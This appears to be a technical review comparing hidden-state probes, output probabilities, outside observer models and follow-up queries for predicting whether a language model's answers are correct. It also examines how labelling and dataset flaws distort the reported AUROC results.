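Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. On the first question, nine answers are right and all ten have a score of 1. On the second, one answer is right and all ten have a score of 0. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* to show how misleading a pooled AUROC can be. AUROC is 0.9 across all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question. A user could use the score to decide which question to trust the model on, but not to choose among the answers to either question.

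Zhou and colleagues tested four scores based on token probabilities on five reasoning models, using maths and science questions. In all 20 combinations of model and score, the score was better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating right answers from wrong ones to the same question. For gpt-oss-20b, all four scores were near chance at the second task.

A well-calibrated score can still be poor at ranking answers to the same question. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) compared confidence scores for nine models. The best-calibrated score was a 0-or-1 rating that the model wrote about its own answer. Its calibration error was 0.005, but it correctly ranked only 52% of pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. P(True) had a calibration error of 0.030 and ranked 62% of the pairs correctly.

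### Testing for hidden knowledge

The most direct test of whether hidden states do better at this task is *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025). It defines a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

K is the same as AUROC within one question, except that ties get no credit instead of half. It is 1 when every right answer scores above every wrong one. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score based on its internal activations has a clearly higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

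Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. They chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model grade them. They added the known correct answer for the 64% of questions where it was missing from the sample.

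The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. The output scores were the answer's probability, its length-normalised form and P(True).

In one example, the question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two of the six candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. For Gemma, the answer probability ranked three pairs correctly, the length-normalised probability two, P(True) five and the probe all eight.

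The headline results are relative gaps, which divide the probe's advantage by the best output score:

relative gap = (K_probe − K_output) / K_output

In the Volvo example, K is 1 for the probe and 0.625 for P(True), so the relative gap is 60% and the absolute gap is 0.375. A relative gap of 40% could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 or from 0.70 to 0.98. The gap also depends on how ties are counted. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and half credit for that tie would reduce the relative gap to 45%.

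The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four relations. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best output score and was the main reason for Llama's small gap. So a model can be much better at checking an answer than at producing it, and its output probabilities can show some of this if the model is prompted to judge the answer.

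### How much the training labels could explain

Unlike the three output scores, the probe used labeled training data. It was trained on one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 questions about the same four relations, and about 200 more questions were used to choose the layer.

Learning which questions are hard can't improve K, and recalibrating an output score on the same labels wouldn't change the order of the answers. But the probe could have learned that certain answers, such as large record labels, are right more often than others. It may also have learned partly to tell ordinary answers from odd ones, because the right answers in its training data were the model's own top answers, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely.

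A fairer baseline would be a blackbox meta-model trained on the same answers, using the three output scores as inputs. The definition of hidden knowledge requires this baseline because the internal score must beat every score based on output probabilities, including trained ones. In Liu and colleagues' comparison with equal supervision, hidden states added more than training did. If the same held here, the labels would explain some of the gap but not most of it. But that comparison pooled answers to different questions, so it is only a rough guide.

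The probe seems to measure more than the answer probability. In 7.2% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right and the known correct answer had a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate.

The practical gain was small. These are the average accuracies for the three models:

| Way of choosing an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
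| Pick the most probable of the sampled answers | 22.3% |
| Pick the sampled answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Same, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |

The probe improves on ordinary generation by 12% in relative terms, but only 2.5 percentage points. The method in the last row can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct answer. Its result shows that the samples often didn't include the correct answer, which was the main obstacle. The comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest output score.

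### Reading the first steps of an answer

Kirin studied both uses together, in the model that passes each token through its layers four times. The probe received hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning about a logic puzzle, and the study included only responses that had not yet stated an answer by that point. On the first set of puzzles, the probe's AUROC for predicting whether the eventual answer would be right was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

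Most of that advantage disappeared once the baseline accounted for question difficulty. On 1,164 new puzzles, a baseline using token confidence and six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of logical steps required, reached 0.681. Adding the hidden states raised this to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The test was demanding because one of the six facts was the correct option, which a real user wouldn't know.

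Hidden states still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same puzzle. Kirin compared 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of them (interval 64% to 83%). The baseline did so in 52%.

However, a simple classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens did just as well, at 75%, so the probe had no clear advantage over the visible text. Both may have picked up signs that the model was about to answer too soon. In 78% of a larger group of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest.

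The result within questions has not been replicated elsewhere so far. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school maths problems and 57% with a related version of the model, and both intervals include chance. When several complete answers to a question were available, the early probe did not measurably improve decisions about when to abstain over a baseline that included how well those answers agreed.

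## Whether the internals must be the model's own

A probe at the end of a question may pick up information specific to the base model, such as whether it has recalled the fact it needs. It may also pick up information any competent reader could notice, such as how obscure the topic is. If probes rely mostly on the second kind, another model's hidden states should predict the base model's mistakes just as well. Users of closed models, who can't see the activations, could then run the same questions and answers through an open model and probe that instead. In one case from Liu and colleagues' 2024 experiments, Gemma's features were better than Llama 2's own at predicting whether Llama 2's answers were correct.

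### The case against self-knowledge

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested for self-knowledge with whole language models instead of probes. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting a correct answer every time would have been about as accurate as either model.

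When the two predictors could also see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of the questions correctly. A strong outside model can check a finished answer, which seems to help more than any information the base model has about itself.

They also trained one small model, Qwen3 8B, on the pooled graded answers of eight language models. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of eight predictors each trained on one model's answers, so other models' mistakes helped predict a given model's mistakes.

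*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes how a probe can predict a model's mistakes even if the model has no self-knowledge. If the model is good at science and poor at history, the probe only has to recognise the question's subject. It can also learn that the model is less likely to get yes/no questions wrong, because a blind guess is right about half the time. Faulty answer keys create another shortcut. One dataset accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as mistakes, and the probe learns which topics have bad keys.

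Seo and colleagues estimate the contribution of self-knowledge by subtraction:

self-knowledge ≈ performance with all information − performance with question information only

They conclude that existing detectors rely heavily on the question. But the formula attributes any predictive information shared by the question and the hidden state to the question alone. Suppose a model's hidden state shows that it recalls little about a certain battle, and the model also does badly on questions about battles in general. Both facts predict the same mistake, and the subtraction counts that shared information as coming from the question.

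According to *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), Chi, Chan and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Do Not Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025) that when a model answers wrongly because it has retrieved the wrong knowledge, its internal states look the same as when it answers correctly. If so, a probe on those states could not catch that kind of mistake, though an outside model that knew the right answer still might.

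### Another model's reading of the same question

Ashuach and colleagues compared a model's own hidden states directly with those of other models. Their base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the last without its supporting documents) and two of mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The procedure was:

1. Let the base model answer every question, and record whether it was right.
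2. Run the same questions through the base model and through each outside model, and store the hidden state at the last token of the question for every fifth layer.
3. For each model's hidden states, train a logistic regression to predict whether the base model was right.
4. Average the AUROC over the layers, and compare the probe on the base model's own states with the best outside probe.

The outside models were the other two language models and an embedding model of similar size. No probe received an answer as input, so the experiment tested whether probes could predict errors before the model answered.

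On the full test sets, the base model's own states had no consistent advantage. On factual questions, they were slightly better than the best outside states for Gemma and about equal to them for Llama and Qwen. In mathematics, probes on outside states matched probes on the model's own states for all three models. Gemma's hidden states were the best outside source in seven of the nine factual comparisons, so its small lead may only mean that it represents questions well in general.

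However, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Suppose two models each get half the questions right and agree on 80% of them. A probe that perfectly predicted the outside model's success would then have an AUROC of 0.80 for the base model, without any information about the base model in particular. A tie on the full test set could therefore mean that neither model has self-knowledge, or that both have it and the outside model's self-knowledge predicts the base model's success about as well as the base model's own.

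### Questions on which the models disagree

To separate these possibilities, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. On these questions, any sign that the outside model will succeed is also a sign that the base model will fail.

They trained the probes on all kinds of questions and used the disagreements only for testing. In the disagreements, the base model's label is always the opposite of the outside model's, so a probe trained on them with the outside model's states could learn to predict that model's own success and reverse the prediction. If it predicted the outside model's success with an AUROC of 0.75, it would also score 0.75 for the base model, again without using any information about the base model.

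With this test, the own-state probes did better in all nine factual comparisons, each by a statistically significant margin, but they still had no advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, which corresponds to the share of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC that the own-state probe closes. The differences in AUROC itself are smaller. The table comes from a second version of the experiment, which added the larger Qwen3 32B as both a base model and an outside model. Each cell gives the own-state probe's lead in AUROC, first on the full test set and then on the disagreements.

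| Base model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017 / +0.023 | +0.018 / +0.034 | +0.021 / +0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.002 / +0.032 | 0.000 / +0.018 | −0.012 / +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005 / +0.016 | −0.010 / +0.015 | −0.007 / +0.015 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.014 / 0.000 | −0.010 / +0.022 | −0.006 / +0.015 |

On MATH, the own-state probes trailed by 0.004 to 0.011 on the disagreements. Their lead on factual questions was larger at the best layer than on average, and the best-layer lead was 0.030 to 0.081 for the three smaller models.

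Even with these gains, the published figures imply that the own-state probes had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the disagreements at the best layer. Shared difficulty doesn't help on these questions, and the probes seem to have had little other signal to use.

The disagreement subset also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. The two models usually agreed in the training data, so signs of the outside model's own success were useful there. Those signs point the wrong way when the models disagree. Some of the gap may therefore come from the outside model's self-knowledge misleading its probe, rather than from the base model's self-knowledge helping. Either way, at least one model's hidden states seem to carry information specific to that model. A more direct test would be the conditional probing that Hewitt and colleagues proposed, which here would compare a probe trained on the outside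 model's states with one trained on both models' states. Ashuach and colleagues did not run that comparison.

A user couldn't pick out the disagreements, because that requires knowing which answers are right. The result on the full set is therefore more relevant to someone who wants a warning on ordinary questions, and on that set an outside model of similar size did about as well as the model itself.

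The difference between subjects is plausible, because whether a model remembers a fact depends on its own training, whereas a maths problem's difficulty depends mostly on the problem. The results by layer fit this explanation, since the factual advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliable from around layer 10 to 15, and grew with depth. But the probe may also have been applied too early to detect self-knowledge in maths, because the models could still write up to 2,048 tokens of working afterwards.

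Ashuach and colleagues also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and ran the list through the base model. On the factual sets, probes on these lists kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. Much of the signal therefore comes from how the model represents the people and things in the question. This doesn't settle whether the signal is private, because a name may be common in one model's training data and rare in another's.

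### An outside model reads the finished answer

An outside model has more information to use once the answer exists. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested whether an outside model can detect if a response is supported by the documents the user supplied. Their model, the observer, processes the documents, the question and the response in one pass and generates nothing. They average its hidden states over the response tokens at one middle layer, reduce the result to 512 numbers, and fit a logistic regression to them.

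The probe was trained on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth and tested on 2,700 others. AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer model to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. One probe covered responses from six generators, including GPT-4, whose activations are not public. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered AUROC by no more than about 0.02.

Pooling responses from different generators raises the headline figures. GPT-4 wrote unsupported content in 9.3% of its responses and Mistral 7B in 55.8%, so detecting a weaker model's style improves a probe's score. When each generator was scored separately, the largest observer's AUROC averaged 0.857, and it was 0.811 for GPT-4.

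Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether any part of the response lacked support, and used its probability of "yes" as the score. This method reached only 0.418 to 0.728, far below the probe. But only the probe was trained on labelled responses, and they tried just one wording of the question.

They did not train the same probe on the generators' own states. The nearest comparison is with ReDeEP, an earlier method that uses the generator's own internals. It scored 0.824 on Llama 2 13B's responses, against the observer's 0.916. This shows that good results are possible without the generator's states, but not that outside states are better, because ReDeEP's score is not fitted to RAGTruth's labels.

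Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, set a harder task, which was to find the exact token where a hallucination begins. In their test on Mistral 7B's answers, only 57 of 11,914 tokens were such starting points. They therefore measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is about 0.005 for random scores. They trained five kinds of classifier on Mistral's own hidden states and on those of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that read the same answers:

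| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent, with rules for valid sequences | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Same, with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT, with rules for valid sequences | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The smaller outside model did better with three classifiers and worse with two. With 57 positive cases and one random seed, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Gupta and Buscaldi call the evidence preliminary, and their claim that an outside model can do better than the generator needs a larger test. The results suggest that Mistral's own states had no great advantage.

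Both tasks differ from predicting whether a model will recall a fact. Any careful reader can check from the text whether a response agrees with a document, but the text may not show whether the model remembered a date or guessed it. Ashuach and colleagues found signs of private information in factual recall.

### Borrowing another model's probabilities

For a closed model, the simplest substitute is another model's output probabilities. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) took multiple-choice answers from GPT-4 and confidence scores from Llama 2 70B. Each score was the probability Llama 2 gave to its own answer, even when GPT-4 had chosen a different one.

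They measured accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, which for random scores equals GPT-4's ordinary accuracy of 73.5%. The results over 12 datasets were:

| Confidence score for GPT-4's answers | Average accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.646 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| Stated confidence, with Llama 2 breaking ties | 83.0% | 0.692 |
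| Weighted mixture of the two | 83.4% | 0.699 |

On its own, the borrowed probability was barely better than GPT-4's stated confidence. It was more useful for breaking ties in that confidence, because GPT-4 used only eight different values and gave 0.9 to half its answers. The gain was much larger for GPT-3.5, whose stated confidence was close to useless. The borrowed probability raised its AUROC from 0.514 to 0.708.

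The method works because the same questions are hard for different models, which is also why outside probes did well on Ashuach and colleagues' full test sets. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a surrogate did better when its correct answers overlapped more with the main model's. Because the score doesn't depend on GPT-4's answer, it can't rank several answers to the same question or flag GPT-4's mistakes on questions that are easy for Llama 2.

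### Asking follow-up questions

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, get more information from the closed model itself. After it answers, they ask it roughly 50 further questions, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", each in a separate request. They train a linear classifier on graded answers, using the probability of "yes" to each follow-up question as an input. They also include the model's confidence before and after answering and, when the original question has fixed options, the probabilities of those options. In this report's terms, this is a learned blackbox meta-model with better inputs.

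They compared it with a linear classifier on the hidden state at the last token. These are the AUROCs for two sizes of Llama 3:

| Questions | 8B: hidden state | 8B: follow-ups | 70B: hidden state | 70B: follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.652 | 0.948 | 0.712 | 0.953 |
| SQuAD | 0.699 | 0.949 | 0.707 | 0.894 |
| BoolQ | 0.786 | 0.840 | 0.865 | 0.901 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.891 | 0.833 | 0.948 | 0.964 |
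| WinoGrande | 0.593 | 0.533 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| HaluEval | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.597 | 0.600 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.978 | 0.858 | 1.000 | 0.790 |

The follow-up questions did far better than the hidden state on the two sets of open-ended questions, Natural Questions and SQuAD. Results elsewhere were mixed, and the hidden state was clearly better on hate speech. Both methods learned from labels, so training alone doesn't explain the differences. But the follow-up classifier is much easier to fit, because it has only about 50 inputs while the hidden state has thousands of activations. Much of the gain on Natural Questions also came from a single follow-up question. Llama 3 8B's confidence after seeing its own answer reached 0.850 without the other follow-ups.

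The large gains did not carry over to OpenAI's models on the same open-ended questions. For GPT-4o mini, the follow-ups reached 0.678 on Natural Questions, slightly below the 0.696 from checking whether repeated answers agreed. They outperformed the next-best method on school maths (0.732 against 0.555) and on programming problems (0.792 against 0.560).

It's also doubtful that the follow-up answers work as introspection. Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated text and still got useful predictions, though generally worse ones. The classifier may be using any consistent difference in how the model responds after right and wrong answers, whether or not the responses describe the model accurately.

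### What closed services return

Access to probabilities varies between services and over time. Shrivastava and colleagues reported that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 returned them in November 2023. Sam and colleagues later obtained the five most likely tokens from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Most of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach in 2025 still returned no probabilities.

Follow-up questions can still work without the model's output probabilities. The user can ask each question several times and count how often the model answers "yes". When Sam and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, AUROC fell by less than 0.02. However, asking 50 questions ten times each would require 500 short replies for every answer judged.

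An observer needs only the text, so it works with any service. For responses based on supplied documents, it is probably the best of these options, because it can read the evidence and one pass takes a fraction of a second. For responses that rely on facts learned in training, the observer must have learned those facts too, as Qwen's success at judging Llama's answers suggests, so the quality of the available open models matters. A user who wants the base model's own activations would have to generate the responses with an open model instead.

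## How comparisons mislead, and whether the gain survives new data

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels marking which answers are right. If the labelling favours one kind of score, hidden states can seem to beat output probabilities without being any better at finding mistakes. A flawed dataset, a weak baseline or a small test set can have the same effect, and some errors instead hide a real gain.

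### Labels that penalise long answers

Many experiments label answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Precision is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the model's answer, and recall divides it by the number of words in the reference. The usual score combines them:

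F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer counts as right if its word-overlap F1 with the reference is above a threshold, often 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Hartford". The answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29 and it counts as wrong. At a threshold of 0.3, every answer longer than five words fails against a one-word reference, even if it is true.

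Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when such errors matter. If they are unrelated to the confidence score, they only pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

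If a and b are both 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. The gap shrinks, but the better score still has the higher AUROC.

Errors in the correctness labels can change how methods rank if those errors are related to a method's score. Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer, and ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, so sequence probability gets credit for assigning low confidence to long answers that are correct. Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty scores under seven ways of labelling answers. Answer length alone was competitive with the real methods under word-overlap labels, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. On 450 answers that people had checked, the language-model judges agreed with people more often than the word-overlap measures did.

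Scores based on hidden states can profit from the same error. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested two of them. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers differ, and effective rank estimates how many dimensions the hidden states occupy. These are AUROCs on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

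| Score | Llama 3.1 8B: ROUGE-L | Judge | Mistral 7B: ROUGE-L | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Effective rank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |

With ROUGE-L labels, both hidden-state scores beat perplexity and semantic entropy on both models. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy is best on both models, and on Llama perplexity also beats the hidden-state scores. Answer length probably explains much of the reversal, because the two hidden-state scores correlate with it at 0.76 to 0.89. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing any facts, AUROC under ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

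Length still matters with better labels. When a judge labelled the answers and the prompt included example answers, the average length of sampled answers still reached 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.784 and 0.635 for perplexity. Santilli and colleagues may have found length less useful because they asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. Rathmayr and colleagues tested the effect of length directly on RAGTruth. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing only responses of similar length lowered their probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.881.

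### Datasets that give the answer away

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, looked for faults in the datasets themselves. They ran 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of the methods on 11 other models. They report that in four of the datasets, the model's input contains both a correct answer and a false one. As a control, they scored each answer by how similar its words were to those of the reference answer, without using a language model.

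The table compares this control with three trained methods. SAPLMA is a linear probe on one layer's hidden state at the last token. DRIFT, the paper's own method, uses the differences between hidden states at four layers. The third is a classifier that uses only statistics of the token log-probabilities, such as their mean and minimum.

| Dataset | Word similarity | SAPLMA | DRIFT | Log-probability classifier |
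|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Legal (court cases) | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| HaluBench (mixed questions) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| RAGTruth (supplied documents) | – | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Word similarity separates true from false answers almost perfectly on HaluEval, so a high AUROC there is little evidence about a model's internal states. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) produced 30,000 of HaluEval's false answers with an automatic two-step procedure, and a detector may learn to recognise that procedure's style. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu let the model answer the questions freely, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

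They flag any result within 0.05 of word similarity as a likely product of the dataset. This rule is only a rough guide, because two scores can have the same AUROC and use different information. They also apply it inconsistently, treating DRIFT's 0.04 lead over word similarity on TruthfulQA as a real internal signal. A more direct test would compare a classifier trained on the text with one trained on the text plus the hidden states.

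On HaluBench, the two probes averaged about 0.88 over the 12 models. Llama's plain log-probability reached only 0.56, which makes the probes' lead look like 0.35. Their lead over the log-probability classifier is 0.15. Even some of that may come from the dataset, because word similarity reached 0.77 and the best probe did about as well with 20 labelled answers as with all of them. A difference that a probe can learn from 20 examples is probably broad, such as style or subject.

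The RAGTruth results are the hardest to accept. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, although their results table has two exceptions, at 0.39 and 0.78. They call the dataset an unsolved problem for methods that use activations. Rathmayr and colleagues trained observer probes that reached 0.879 to 0.894 on the same dataset. They also cite an earlier result of 0.803 for SAPLMA, which scored 0.46 in *PARALLAX*.

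RAGTruth consists of stored responses by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models, and its human labels apply only to those responses. Llama 3.3 was therefore given text that other models had written, as the successful observers were, so the origin of the responses doesn't explain the difference. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead attached the old labels to new responses from Llama 3.3, scores near chance would be unavoidable.

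The number of labels is a more likely cause. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 400 responses for training and 100 for testing, while Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090 for training and 2,700 for testing. DRIFT computes 49,164 features for Llama 3.3 70B, or more than 120 for each of the 400 training responses. Even with 15,090 responses, Rathmayr and colleagues found that probes on all the activations almost memorised the training set, and that limiting the probes to 512 components raised test AUROC by 0.03 to 0.10. With only 100 test responses, about 31 of them unsupported, an uninformative score would usually have an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62.

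*PARALLAX* is also weak evidence about a model's confidence in its own answers. HaluBench has exactly 250 passes and 250 failures. Twelve models writing their own answers would be unlikely to produce that split, so the models probably read stored answers there too. Token probabilities for text a model didn't write partly measure how unusual the wording is, which hurts the output-based methods. The clearest result for answers that Llama wrote itself is DRIFT's 0.62 on HaluEval. Individual figures also need some caution, since the paper reports an AUROC of 0.55 for DRIFT on MedHallu in its main results and 0.89 in an appendix.

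### Nineteen inputs trained on the same labels

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, varied one design choice at a time. Five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered about 1,000 questions from each of seven datasets. Three datasets have short factual questions (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), two have yes/no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and two have multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA and ARC). For each model and dataset, the researchers trained a linear probe on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. They repeated this for 19 inputs built from hidden states, output probabilities, attention weights (how strongly each part of the network draws on each earlier token) or combinations of these.

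These are the AUROCs for ten of the inputs, averaged over models and datasets:

| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 |
| Attention to the question relative to the answer | 0.824 |
| Attention to the two preceding tokens, plus the highest probability | 0.820 |
| Hidden state at the last token and layer | 0.819 |
| Attention to the two preceding tokens | 0.812 |
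| Ten highest probabilities at every layer | 0.765 |
| Internal Variance | 0.756 |
| Ten highest output probabilities | 0.753 |
| Entropy | 0.583 |
| Highest output probability | 0.572 |

Internal Variance consists of just three numbers, which are the entropy and two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers.

The best hidden-state probe beats the highest output probability by 0.256, but the ten highest output probabilities by only 0.075. About 70% of the apparent gain is therefore available without activations, given the same labels and a few more output probabilities. The remaining 0.075 is somewhat larger than the average gain of 0.044 that Liu and colleagues found in their comparison with equal supervision.

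Averaging over tokens may partly explain why the single-number scores are weak. For four of the datasets, the prompt required the model to write "Answer:" before its choice, so the average includes tokens to which the model gave a probability close to 1. The hidden states are averaged over the same tokens, but a probe with thousands of inputs has more ways to reduce their effect.

Adding the highest output probability to internal signals helped a little, raising the attention probe's AUROC from 0.812 to 0.820 and a density score's from 0.648 to 0.660. Srey and colleagues did not combine raw hidden states with the ten highest output probabilities, the best output-based input, so it's unclear how much the hidden states would add to it. Intermediate layers' provisional predictions added little to the final prediction (0.765 with them, 0.753 without), so most of what the raw hidden states contribute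 must come from something other than these predictions.

Probes reached a useful AUROC with 128 to 256 labelled answers, and more labels improved it modestly. Roy and colleagues' probes, with about 400 answers, mostly did worse than token confidence, perhaps because they used early token positions. Small neural networks improved results on the weaker inputs but did little for the strong ones, and they generally transferred worse than linear probes.

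The source of the training labels mattered too. Srey and colleagues had a person check 100 answers from each of the three factual datasets. On SciQ, ROUGE-L labels matched the person's 55% of the time, while labels from a language-model judge matched them 94% of the time. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC, although this comparison favours them somewhat if the test labels came from the same judge.

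### New tasks and open-ended text

Srey and colleagues then tested probes on datasets that they had not trained on. These results are for Qwen3 8B:

| Input to the probe | Same type of question | Different type of question |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the question relative to the answer | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Hidden states, averaged | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state at the last token and layer | 0.792 | 0.603 |
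| Internal Variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest output probabilities | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Highest output probability | 0.585 | 0.571 |
| Entropy | 0.389 | 0.421 |

The probe on raw hidden states kept most of its accuracy on a new dataset with the same type of question, but lost a lot when the type changed. Orgad and colleagues' probes also failed to carry over to tasks that needed different skills. Internal Variance lost almost no accuracy, perhaps because a probe with three weights can learn few patterns specific to one dataset.

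Srey and colleagues count the ten highest output probabilities among the more robust inputs, but on a different type of question these probabilities scored only 0.588, below the averaged hidden states. The inputs ranked in a substantially different order for Gemma 3 12B, so the success of Internal Variance may not extend to every model.

A linear probe on a single number can learn only whether high values indicate right or wrong answers. The results for entropy are below chance because the trained probe often learned the direction that was wrong for the new dataset. Treating low entropy as confidence, without any training, avoids this risk.

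The hardest test used open-ended text. Three models wrote about 500 people, books, cities, films and other subjects. Srey and colleagues split each text into single claims and had a language model judge whether each claim was true. They trained some probes on all seven question datasets together and others on 256 claims from biographies. The AUROCs below are averages over eight other sets of subjects, with a sampling error of about 0.01:

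| Score | Training labels | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | none | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Energy | none | 0.684 | 0.627 | 0.616 |
| Semantic entropy (five samples) | none | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Hidden state at the last token and layer | question datasets | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Hidden state at the last token and layer | 256 biography claims | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
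| Internal Variance | question datasets | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Best probe or combination of probes | question datasets | 0.687 | 0.615 | 0.664 |

Plain entropy, which needs no labels, did about as well as the best of the probes trained on questions. The last-token hidden-state probe had beaten entropy by 0.24 on familiar questions, but here it fell 0.02 to 0.11 behind. On the biographies, training this probe on 256 labelled claims from the same domain instead of the question datasets raised its AUROC by 0.11 to 0.23 across all three models. It then beat entropy for Qwen (0.782 against 0.669) and Gemma (0.741 against 0.691), but still lost for Llama (0.661 against 0.756).

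Some of the drop may come from the labels. The judge had reference texts for that set of biographies but relied on its own knowledge for the other subjects. A judge that works well on one kind of text can also fail on another. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with a person on 94% to 98% of the factual answers but marked every claim about books in the checked sample as true, so Srey and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4 mini for the open-ended text.

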